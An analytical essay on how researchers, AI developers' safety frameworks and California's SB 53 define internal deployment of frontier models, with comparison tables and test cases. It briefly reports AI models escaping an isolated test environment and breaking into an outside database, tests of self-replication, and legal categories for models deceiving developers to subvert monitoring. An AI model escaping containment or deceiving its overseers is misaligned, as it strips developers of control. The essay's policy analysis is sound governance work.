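# Defining internal deployment of frontier AI models

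## How a frontier model moves from training to public release

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that developed it. The term mostly applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A small number of developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models and sell access to them. Their employees use new models before customers can, and sometimes use models that customers never get, to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Laws and company policies often attach duties to the "deployment" of a model, but it is often unclear whether use by the company's own staff counts.

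### The stages

Developers follow no single procedure, but a frontier model typically goes through something like this:

1. *Pre-training.* The developer runs an enormous body of text, code and images through the model while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next.
2. *Post-training.* Engineers train the model further on example answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the good attempts. After this it follows instructions, uses tools and refuses some requests.
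3. *Snapshots.* All through training, engineers save copies of the weights. They can load a snapshot and run it like a finished model while training carries on without it.
4. *Capability and safety tests.* Staff measure what the model can do (find security holes in software, say) and how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it.
5. *First use by staff.* A few employees start giving the model real work, such as fixing a bug in the company's own code.
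6. *Wider use by staff.* Access spreads to other teams, and the model becomes an everyday tool.
7. *Early access for outsiders.* Testers, partner companies or governments get the model ahead of the public. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before its public release, as Epoch AI noted in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).
8. *Public release.* Anyone can use the model through a product or a paid interface, or can download the weights.

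In practice the stages overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", which puts stage 6 before the end of stage 2. Outside testing can also start before a model is finished. While OpenAI was still changing GPT-4, it gave several versions to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. The testers could not train those versions further, and they never had the version that OpenAI launched, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that a reliable judgement would need experiments on the final version.

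Employees continue to use a model internally after its public release, often with fewer restrictions than customers face, so Charnock and colleagues distinguish "internally deployed" from "unreleased".

### Models, systems and what they may touch

To use a model, a developer has to run its weights inside software that feeds it text and acts on its output. The model and this software together form a system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, also counts prompts and searchable databases as part of the system, because they strongly influence what it can do. For example, one of GPT-4's outside testers connected the model to five tools outside its weights: a literature search, a molecule search, a web search, a chemical catalogue and a planner for chemical synthesis. With these tools, GPT-4 found purchasable alternatives to a given compound,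 which was a leukaemia drug in the example OpenAI published.

An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps with little human input. The Alignment Research Center built a crude one out of GPT-4, using a loop that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. The agent was ineffective at replicating on its own.

What an agent can accomplish or damage depends heavily on its permissions, meaning what it may read, change or run. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), developers can give internal systems permissions that they never give customers, such as reading the company's private code, writing to experimental code and starting training runs. An internal research assistant might be able to execute code on the developer's servers, even though a customer's chatbot built on the same weights cannot.

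Sometimes the weights differ as well. A helpful-only model is a version trained to comply with requests, without the refusals built into the released version. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of an image generator. The helpful-only version will produce a photorealistic picture of any scene, while the public version has refusal training, watermarks or filters on user requests. Companies often use helpful-only language models for research, according to Kwon and Casper. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives some sense of the difference by printing answers from an early version beside answers from the launch version. When asked for roast jokes about a Muslim man who uses a wheelchair, the early version wrote bigoted ones, while the launch version offered to help with something more light-hearted.

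Developers publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit severe risks, and system cards, which report their findings about particular models. Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that models with highly effective supporting software might not be very far from that threshold (quoted in Pistillo 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Internal use of a model may begin before these documents are ready. In January 2025, METR complained that many frameworks, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, concentrated on tests before *public* deployment. It also complained that developers who announce a model only at release leave the public unaware of it until then.

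### How long a model stays inside

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Pistillo, citing the system card, writes that the model had by then been available inside the company for six months. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, describes six months before the release as a period of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. Both descriptions can be true, but the first suggests that staff may already have relied on the model for their daily work, while the second suggests an unfinished product that was still being tested. Neither source establishes how much ordinary work OpenAI's employees did with GPT-4 in that time.

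Frontier models normally seem to stay inside the company for months before release. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers, makes that claim about each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The most specific recent dates come from an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's AI research that METR published on 5 November 2026. As The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR described three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October respectively. When METR published, Model 2 had therefore been unreleased for at least three months after training, and Model 4 for perhaps only a few weeks.

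These intervals are hard to compare with GPT-4's. They are minimums, since none of the three models had been released yet. They also run from the end of training, whereas Pistillo counts GPT-4's six months from when it became available to staff. If Anthropic's employees were already using its models during training, as they did with Mythos, Model 2 had been used internally for more than three months.

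Knowing how far ahead an internal model is in time also doesn't show how much better it is. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a job would have taken them under other conditions. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the news site Axios reported that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than the public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Outsiders have no way to check this.

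Some models are never released publicly. METR identified an Anthropic model from 2022 that was still unreleased four years later, and Google's engineers have an internal-only coding assistant called Gemini for Google. Other cases are undecided. OpenAI said on 18 November that it had delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra to bring the model up to the company's safety standards, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Until a model is released, outsiders cannot tell whether it is late or permanently internal, and the developer may not have decided.

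Companies may keep more models internal in future. Of the 20 participants in the interview study who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One participant described a middle course, in which a company keeps its large model internal and sells cheaper models distilled from it, meaning trained to imitate its outputs. This would protect the large model from competitors who might distil it themselves. Other interviewees pointed to pressures against keeping models internal, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities. The sample is small and these are only forecasts, but the same Axios report, as TRT Haber relayed it in *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*, described talk inside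 the companies and among researchers of reserving future top models for in-house use.

### Has deployment begun when only employees use the model?

Suppose a law requires a developer to complete a risk assessment before it deploys a frontier model. If "deploys" means public release, the assessment for GPT-4 would have been due in March 2023, and Anthropic's unreleased 2022 model would never have needed one. If it means making the model available to staff, the GPT-4 assessment would have been due about six months earlier. The law therefore needs to settle whether a duty that begins at "deployment" has begun when only employees use the model, and Kwon and Casper put nearly the same question to policymakers.

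METR argues that testing a powerful model only before public release is too late, because the model can harm people who are not its users during months of internal use. Thieves can steal the weights, an employee can misuse the model, or an agent can pursue goals that nobody intended. METR grants that testing before release makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the consumer, and would make sense for AI if most of the harm came from malicious customers or mass adoption. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case of the kind METR worries about. Versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, together with a more capable pre-release model, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, as Transformer recounted in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

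That incident happened during a test, though, and few people would call every test a deployment. A workable definition has to specify who has access to the model, for what purpose, with what permissions, and when deployment begins.

A developer might give access to five researchers, to all its staff, or to staff and partners in a programme like Glasswing, and at some point in that range the deployment is no longer "internal". Its purpose might be to test the model or to get work done, though an engineer who asks a new model to fix a real bug and notes how well it does is doing both. Permissions matter because the same snapshot can be limited to a chat window, where a person reads every answer, or be allowed to start training runs on the company's computers.

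The start of internal deployment may be the hardest part to define. A rule that applies only after training ends will miss some of the use it was written to cover. For example, a growing number of Anthropic employees worked with snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training.

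## How researchers and developers define internal deployment

Under most published definitions, a deployment is internal if only the developer's own people can use the model. A few researchers instead define it by what the model does inside the company, or by how the staff's version differs from the customers' version. All of these definitions cover an unreleased model that hundreds of employees use every day for research, but they differ once that case changes slightly, for example if one outsider is given a login.

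### Who can use the model

Stix and colleagues wrote the definition that most later work repeats or adapts. They define internal deployment as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Deployment therefore starts as soon as staff can use the system, even if nobody does. The definition applies to systems rather than models. Because Stix and colleagues count prompts and databases as part of a system, a company could have two systems with identical weights, one internal and one public.

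They drew on a sentence in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 AI experts wrote together. Those experts divided deployment into internal deployment, "for use by the system's developer", and external deployment, "either publicly or to private customers". Nothing in that sentence stops a model from having both kinds of user at once. Stix and colleagues added "exclusively", which turns the two forms into alternatives. As soon as one customer can use a system, it no longer counts as internally deployed, even if every employee still relies on it. (Charnock and colleagues later cited the *International AI Safety Report* as a source of the exclusive definition, but the sentence that Stix and colleagues quote doesn't contain the word.)

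The extra word suited their subject because Stix and colleagues were worried about systems that nobody outside the company can examine, and they expected a growing number of systems never to be released. They also limited their analysis to highly advanced systems with broad capabilities. A small, specialised model that only staff use would meet the definition too, but they thought such a model would seldom pose a severe risk. One exception they gave was a model that monitors other models.

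Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* allows more access by outsiders. It defines an internal *model* rather than an act of deployment. As quoted by Pistillo, it describes internal models as systems "only accessible to company employees", "and perhaps to a few external experts" who have the company's permission. This fits what developers do in practice, since it would be odd to say that GPT-4 stopped being an internal model when the Alignment Research Center began to test it.

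But "a few" has no upper limit, and it's unclear what the experts may do with their access. The engineers at Anthropic's Glasswing partners are surely experts, but their work with Claude Mythos Preview looks more like early customer access than testing.

Pistillo adapts his definition from Stix and colleagues, but it's hard to tell whether he considers exclusive access a requirement for internal deployment or just the usual situation. He first describes a provider (the EU's term for a developer that brings a model to market) that makes a model or system available "for use within the provider itself", without mentioning anyone else. In the next sentence, the provider uses it "only within the provider's walls" instead of releasing it. He then lists exclusivity of access among the things that vary from one internal deployment to another, and adds that it can be temporary or permanent.

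The strictest wording is in Meta's April 2026 safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which limits the term "internal deployment" to models "exclusively available to Meta personnel".

All of these definitions work poorly for a model that is still in training. Normally, only the engineers training it have access to it. Read literally, a definition based on access alone would count a half-trained snapshot as internally deployed from the first time somebody loaded it to check for errors. I doubt any of these writers intended this, but their definitions need a criterion besides access to rule it out.

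### What the model does

Kwon and Casper define an internally deployed system as one that is available "exclusively within the developing organization" and is "functioning, performing tasks, and generating value". They contrast this with development, in which people have built a tool that isn't yet operational. On this view, a model snapshot is still in development while engineers only run it through benchmarks, and it becomes internally deployed once they give it a backlog of real bugs to fix.

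This is closer to how people ordinarily use the word "deployed", but "generating value" can't be a strict requirement. An agent that spends a night corrupting the company's training code has performed many tasks and generated no value, and it is the sort of system that Kwon and Casper want regulators to know about. A safety test, on the other hand, is valuable to the company that runs it. "Performing tasks" is probably the part that matters, though somebody still has to decide whether a test is a task.

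Kwon and Casper's own examples also don't fit well with the word "exclusively". Their first example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which a company like Anthropic can configure to reach its private code and infrastructure, but which Anthropic also sells to the public. Another is Elon Musk's announcement that Grok would read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. The public can use Grok too. These examples only count as internal deployment if "system" means one particular configuration, with its own data and permissions. Kwon and Casper do seem to mean this, because they stress that an internal system can pose quite different risks from an external one built on the same model.

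Charnock and colleagues drop "exclusively" on purpose. They define internally deployed models as those "deployed within labs to conduct privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. Their list of such tasks consists of:

- AI research and development
- machine learning engineering
- generating training data
- evaluating models
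- alignment and safety research
- maintaining the core infrastructure for development and deployment

Charnock and colleagues chose this definition because one that requires exclusive internal access leaves out models that do safety-critical work inside a company and are also sold outside it. For example, if Anthropic's engineers use a commercial Claude model to maintain the code that trains its successor, that model is internally deployed under this definition, but not under the exclusive one unless the engineers' set-up counts as a separate system.

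Stix and colleagues had already described "privileged application", the use of a system for high-value work such as automating research, as one characteristic of internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues make something very similar the defining feature. Their list of uses leaves out plenty of internal work. Pistillo, for example, mentions a developer's legal and human resources departments as possible users. Kwon and Casper worry about a highly capable system that analyses detailed data on customers' behaviour and emotional responses to make a product more engaging. Such a system could do a lot of harm even if it were never used for AI research. The definition also uses the word "deployed" without defining it, so it separates important internal uses from unimportant ones but doesn't establish when any of them begins.

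*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide for companies that have to report the risks of internal use to regulators. It instead uses the term "internal use", which covers every unreleased model and any released model that staff run with enhanced capabilities, expanded access or reduced safety filters.

The definitions from Charnock et al. and Delaney et al. will often give the same result in practice, because a model that maintains training code normally needs access that no customer's copy has. They would differ if an engineer pasted training code into the ordinary public chatbot, because the task is privileged but the model is the same one everyone else uses.

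### "Internal usage"

METR used another phrase, "internal usage", without defining it, throughout its January 2025 essay arguing that testing before public release comes too late. In that essay, "deployment" means public deployment, and METR calls models kept in-house "undeployed".

METR's vocabulary makes a useful distinction between using a model and merely possessing it. If a company ends internal usage of a model, the risks from that usage end too, but someone could still steal the weights. The same security risk exists if a company trains a dangerous model and never uses it.

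The choice of phrase doesn't seem deliberate, because METR has since used others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares 12 companies' safety frameworks, describes evaluations as informing whether it is safe to deploy a model "externally or internally". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns agents "used inside frontier AI developers", and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the same exercise with the words "deployed internally". Pistillo treats "internal use", "internal usage" and "internal deployment" as synonyms, and quotes Steven Adler of the newsletter Clear-Eyed AI as defining a company's internal use of AI as internal deployment.

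Internal use and internal deployment are the same thing for most purposes, but the terms become confusing when one organisation uses "deploy" sometimes to include internal use and sometimes to exclude it. Pistillo quotes two of Anthropic's system cards from 2026. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it "deployed several snapshots" for provisional internal use during late-stage training. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that it had used versions of the model substantially inside the company "before deploying it". Deployment began during training under the first wording, but under the second, staff could use a model heavily for months before deployment began. An outsider who wanted to know when Anthropic deployed a model would need to work out which sense the company was using.

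### Meta's five kinds of deployment

Meta's framework contains an explicit list. In an appendix on terminology, Meta describes deployment as the different ways in which it may deploy, release or give access to its models, and names five:

- *Internal deployment*: the model is available only to Meta personnel.
- *Limited deployment*: Meta releases a "final version" to a limited set of vetted and trustworthy outsiders.
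- *Controlled deployment*: a small percentage of a product's users get the model before everyone else, for example in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of users.
- *Closed release*: the model is widely available in Meta's products, but outsiders don't get the weights.
- *Open release*: Meta publishes the weights.

Meta defines development separately, as "training, fine-tuning, and evaluating Frontier AI models before deployment or release". It acknowledges that neither the industry nor regulators agree on how to define some of these terms, and says it may revise its definitions if a consensus emerges.

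Meta's commitments depend on the kind of deployment. For each closed or open release of a frontier model, it promises a public report on capabilities, tests and safeguards. Before a controlled deployment that is reasonably likely to be more capable than earlier ones in a dangerous area, it promises a preliminary assessment. For internal use, it promises to assess the risk of catastrophe regularly and to give the authorities a summary "as appropriate". Meta therefore treats an employee's access to a new model as a form of deployment, but that access doesn't by itself lead to a public report.

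The definition's effect on Meta's risk thresholds is less clear. If a model reaches the "high" threshold, Meta will deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Since deployment includes internal deployment, this should mean that staff can't use such a model until the safeguards work. But Meta also notes that not every requirement applies to every type of deployment, and it doesn't specify which types the rule for the high threshold covers.

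The instruction for a high-risk model was "Do not release" in the previous version of the framework, from February 2025, and is now "Deploy with mitigations". The change lets Meta release a high-risk model to customers once it has added enough safeguards, but it may also make the rule stricter for use by staff, because the old instruction, on its face, concerned only release.

Some situations don't fit the list. Limited deployment requires a final version, so the label would not apply if Meta gave outside testers an unfinished snapshot, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Meta would presumably call this development, which includes evaluation. But if a partner company used the snapshot for its own business, it would not be evaluating the model, and the model would no longer be exclusive to Meta personnel. The list may be incomplete, since Meta writes that deployment "may include" these five kinds.

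Meta's definition also treats deployment as coming after development, but the two overlap when employees rely on a snapshot of a model that is still in training, as Anthropic's employees did with Opus 4.6.

### What other developers' frameworks count

How broadly other developers define "deployment" affects when they must assess a model. The table gives the rules on this timing that METR quoted in December 2025 for six developers, with Meta's April 2026 framework for comparison. Anthropic has since replaced the version shown with version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026.

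| Developer and framework | When an assessment is due | Does the rule reach use by staff? | Limiting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | At a new or updated deployment that might reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Yes, for agents "deployed only internally" | "significant" agents; a "substantial increase" in capability |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.0 | At the first external deployment, and again for versions with meaningful new capabilities | Not by itself, though parts of the assessment happen during development | "external"; elsewhere, "high-stakes" internal deployments |
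| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 | When a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that had a full assessment | Yes in effect, because the rule doesn't depend on deployment | "notably" |
| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | During and after pre-training, before deployment, and at least every six months | "Deployment" is unqualified, but the six-monthly check doesn't depend on release | None in this rule |
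| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* | On an ongoing basis, including during training and before deployment | "Deployment" is unqualified | None in this rule |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | Models must meet set scores before "system deployment" | "Deployment" is unqualified | None in this rule |
| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2 | Regularly for internal use; separate rules for controlled deployments and releases | Yes, by definition | None in the definition |

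OpenAI mentions staff use most directly, but only for agentic systems that represent a substantial increase in the capability frontier. A model that only matched the frontier wouldn't meet this condition, even if thousands of employees used it with broad permissions. However, this is just one example of what the framework covers. Another is a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions, and OpenAI could treat removing safeguards for staff as such a change. But the changes it names are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features, which sound more like changes for customers.

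The definition of "deployment" matters less for OpenAI's "Critical" models than for those one capability level below, which it calls "High". OpenAI requires safeguards for High models before it deploys them. It requires safeguards for Critical models during development, whether or not it plans to deploy them, so a Critical model that stays inside the company is still covered.

Google DeepMind ties its main assessment to the "first external deployment of a new frontier AI model". A model that stays internal, like Gemini for Google, never reaches that point. Such a model may still be tested, because Google DeepMind also carries out parts of its assessment during development, and the end of a training run can prompt new tests. Delaney and colleagues also point to a passage in the same framework about safeguards for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model might well undermine human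 control. Google DeepMind therefore counts use by staff as a kind of deployment.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's measure of the scale of training, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements since the last assessment. A model could meet either condition while only employees had it, so the conditions did not depend on how internal deployment was defined. According to Delaney and colleagues, version 3.0 has a threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" and lists autonomous sabotage inside the company as a potential threat. Employees' use of a model can create this risk even if the model is never released.

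Microsoft, Amazon and xAI do not specify whose "deployment" they mean in these rules. This matters less for Microsoft, because its six-monthly assessment would cover a model kept internal for as long as GPT-4 was.

xAI's thresholds suggest that it has outside users in mind. One condition for deploying a system is that it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A helpful-only model would almost certainly fail. If "deployment" included use by staff, xAI's researchers couldn't use a helpful-only model at all. They might in fact have such a ban, but it seems likelier that the threshold is for products.

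The limiting words refer to different things. OpenAI's "significant" and "substantial" describe how capable the system is, while Google DeepMind's "high-stakes" describes what could go wrong. In January 2025, METR advised testing models before "widespread internal usage", which refers to how many people use them. A powerful new agent used by three researchers could be significant and high-stakes without being widespread. California's law uses the word "extensively", which Kwon and Casper criticise because the law doesn't define it. None of these terms has a numerical threshold, so in practice each developer decides when its own internal use is large or risky enough to count.

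### Three test cases

To see how the definitions differ, suppose researchers at a company use an unreleased model every day to write training code.

*Case A*: the company also gives a login to one outside expert.

*Case B*: the company opens a new, unreleased model to all its staff, but nobody has used it yet.

*Case C*: the company has released the model, and its researchers run a version with the safeguards removed.

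Is the model internally deployed?

| Definition | Case A: one outsider | Case B: nobody uses it | Case C: released, but staff use it without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | No, if read strictly | Yes | Only if the staff version is a separate system |
| Acharya and Delaney | Yes | Yes | Only if the staff version is a separate system |
| Meta | No | Yes | Only if the staff version is a separate model |
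| Kwon and Casper | No | Unclear | Only if the staff version is a separate system |
| Charnock and colleagues | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if it does privileged tasks |
| Delaney and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Case A has already happened. From February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risks from agents inside the companies. Under a strict reading of "exclusively", these models stopped being internally deployed when METR gained access, even though their internal use was the reason for the assessment.

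Stix and colleagues' definition might still cover a system that outsiders test. It requires that the system be available exclusively *for* the developing organisation, and one could argue that an outside tester works for the organisation's benefit. Kwon and Casper's "within" and Meta's "personnel" are harder to read as including outside testers.

If a regulator attached a duty to "internal deployment" in the strict sense, a developer could escape the duty by giving one outside expert access to the model. Acharya and Delaney's exception for a few experts closes this loophole, but the regulator must then decide how many experts to allow. I think it is simpler to treat the internal deployment as continuing when an outsider gets access, and to apply separate rules to the outsider's access. The sentence in the *International AI Safety Report* allows this, because it does not rule out internal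 and external deployment at the same time.

In case B, definitions based on availability and those based on use give different answers. Stix and colleagues, Acharya and Delaney, and Meta all count the model as internally deployed from the moment it is available. Delaney and colleagues count it because it is unreleased. Kwon and Casper's definition supports both answers, because the company has made the system available but the system isn't performing any tasks. For Charnock and colleagues, the answer depends on whether "deployed to conduct privileged tasks" refers to what the company intends or to what the model does. The second reading seems more natural.

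For timing a safety check, it is more practical to define a model as deployed once it is available to employees than once someone uses it, even though an idle model can't sabotage anything. The company knows when it opened access, but the first use could come from any employee a minute later and could have serious consequences. A check that only becomes due at first use would therefore be too late. Use is a better guide to how much risk the company has taken on, and a regulator would want logs of what the model did to assess that risk.

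Case C is the hardest test of the word "exclusively", and the result depends on what the company must have exclusive access to. If it is the *model*, then internal deployment ended when the company released a safer version to customers, because the public then had the model too. The definition would no longer cover the more dangerous version without refusals, even though researchers still have it, its permissions are unchanged, and an employee could misuse it just as easily as before.

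Stix and colleagues, and Kwon and Casper, avoid this result by looking at the *system* instead. The version without safeguards is then a separate system that only staff can use, so its deployment is internal. If the researchers removed the refusals by further training, the weights also differ, and Meta could call that version a separate model.

However, a developer's internal set-up almost always differs from its product in some way, whether in a prompt, a database or the code that the model can read. If every such difference creates a new system, then the word "exclusively" rules out little more than employees' use of exactly the same chatbot as the public. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, because the word doesn't specify them. Delaney and colleagues do specify the differences they care about: capabilities, access and safety filters.

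"Exclusively" does convey the important point that outsiders have had no chance to examine the model, but "unreleased" conveys it more clearly, and Charnock and colleagues already distinguish "unreleased" from "internally deployed". However, a definition without any limit would cover every model that a developer both sells and uses, including a chatbot that drafts its staff's emails. This is why Charnock and colleagues limit their definition to privileged tasks, and why Delaney and colleagues count a released model only when the staff's version goes beyond the public one.

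## What United States laws count as deployment and as internal use

Most researchers, and Meta in its framework, treat use by a developer's own staff as a kind of deployment. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois define deployment more narrowly, as making a model available to somebody else, and refer to staff use separately as "internal use". A company can therefore use a model heavily in-house for months, and be subject to some legal duties, without having deployed it under these laws.

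### California's definition of "deploy"

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The enacted text, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model it intends to take past that threshold. If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

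To "deploy" a frontier model, under the act, is to make it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The act doesn't define "third party", but a company's employees are not third parties to it on any ordinary reading. OpenAI's staff could have used GPT-4 as much as they liked in the six months before its release without OpenAI deploying it in this sense. (It is less clear whether a subsidiary is a third party. The act defines "affiliate", but uses the word only for adding up revenue.)

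Deployment in this sense can still begin long before public release. The developer only has to make the model available to one outside customer, even if that customer never uses it.

The act then excludes third-party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4 would fall under this exclusion. Because this purpose only has to be the primary one, a tester can also use the model for some ordinary work without turning the test into a deployment. But the act doesn't specify whether the developer's or the third party's purpose counts, and the two may differ when a partner company gets an early preview.

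The exclusion also covers only work on the model that the developer is sharing. If a developer lent its model to another company to help train a different model, the borrower would not be developing or evaluating the borrowed model, so on a literal reading the loan would count as deployment.

### "Internal use" and "extensively"

SB 53 uses the phrase "internal use" several times but never defines it. The ordinary meaning is use by the developer's own people. The law's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which suggests that use is a different activity from the other three. The line between use and deployment is fairly clear, because deployment requires a third party, but use is harder to separate from development. For example, an engineer who asks a model snapshot to debug the code that is training it is both using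 and developing the model.

Internal use covers released models as well as unreleased ones, because the act refers to a developer's internal use of "its frontier models" without further condition. For example, staff use a model internally when they write code with it, even if customers can also buy it. Delaney and colleagues use a narrower definition, which excludes a released model that staff use in the same form as the public. They recognise the difference, and advise developers to send at least a brief report on any model above the compute threshold, even if it is no riskier than the developer's public models.

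The act uses the word "extensively" only once, where it requires a large developer's published framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards as part of "the decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". It gives no number of users, hours or tasks that would make use extensive. Depending on what one counts, the term could cover three researchers running a thousand copies of an agent day and night, or 2,000 employees each asking a chatbot one question a week. In practice the developer first judges whether its use is extensive. To challenge that judgement, the state's Attorney General, who alone can sue under these provisions, would have to persuade a court that it was wrong.

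The word qualifies the review that precedes a decision, but not the separate requirement to manage catastrophic risk from internal use, nor the summaries that developers send to the state. A company that gives a new model to five people can argue that no formal review is due yet, but not that the use is too small to be internal use.

### Which duties begin when

The duties in SB 53 have different triggers, and only the first one below depends on deployment.

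| Duty | Which developers | What sets it off | Does it cover a model that only staff use? | Who gets the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more content from large ones | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | No | The public |
| Frontier AI framework | Large ones | Being a large frontier developer | Yes | The public, with redactions |
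| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Large ones | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Yes | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Discovering a critical safety incident | Yes | Usually the Office of Emergency Services |

The transparency report is due by the time a developer deploys a model, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need one. A system card can serve as the report. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

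The framework covers ten topics, including review before deployment or extensive internal use, catastrophic risk from internal use (including the risk that a model circumvents oversight), and the security of "unreleased model weights". The security topic covers even a model that nobody is using, which METR pointed out could still be stolen.

The statute requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" reviewing the adequacy of its safeguards, but as Delaney and colleagues observe, it sets no minimum standard for the plan. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a stricter requirement, in which the company must explain, before extensive internal use, what safeguards are in place and why it believes they are adequate. A separate clause makes the framework binding by requiring a large developer to comply with it or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a promise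 to test every model before employees use it enforceable, for example, but demands little of a company that promises little.

*The summaries* cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". Both Delaney and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues describe them as required reports on internal risk, but strictly the developer sends a summary of assessments it has made. A developer that made none in a quarter could claim to have nothing to send, although it might then be violating its own framework, which has to describe how it assesses these risks.

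Some recent models have also gone from internal use to public announcement in less than the three months between summaries. According to Delaney and colleagues, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. A developer that filed one summary on 23 February and the next three months later would have complied with the act without telling the state about such a model until well after its announcement. The developer can also choose a longer interval if it is "reasonable" and the developer notifies the office in writing.

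*Incident reports* are due within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. It doesn't matter whether the model is public, internal or still in testing, but the incident has to be one of four kinds:

- Somebody accesses, alters or steals the weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
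- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control.
- The developer loses control of the model, causing death or bodily injury.
- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

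Only the fourth kind can occur without harming anyone, and it is the most likely to arise from internal use. It excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion makes sense because developers build tests to elicit deception from their models, and would otherwise have to report every test in which a model deceived them.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a test, is harder to classify. The first three categories don't apply unless someone was hurt or the damage was enormous. The fourth would apply only if the models had deceived *OpenAI* to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If they had, OpenAI might still have to report the incident despite the exception for evaluations, because a test designed to measure hacking is not necessarily designed to elicit deception.

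The act's protections for whistleblowers don't depend on deployment either. An employee whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a model, even if nobody outside the company knows the model exists. Other employees can rely only on the state's general whistleblower law.

### Where outside evaluators fall

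In 2026, four companies let METR assess their internal models. Giving METR access did not count as deployment under SB 53, because the access was for evaluation. But METR's work with the models was not clearly "internal use" either, because METR isn't part of any of those companies.

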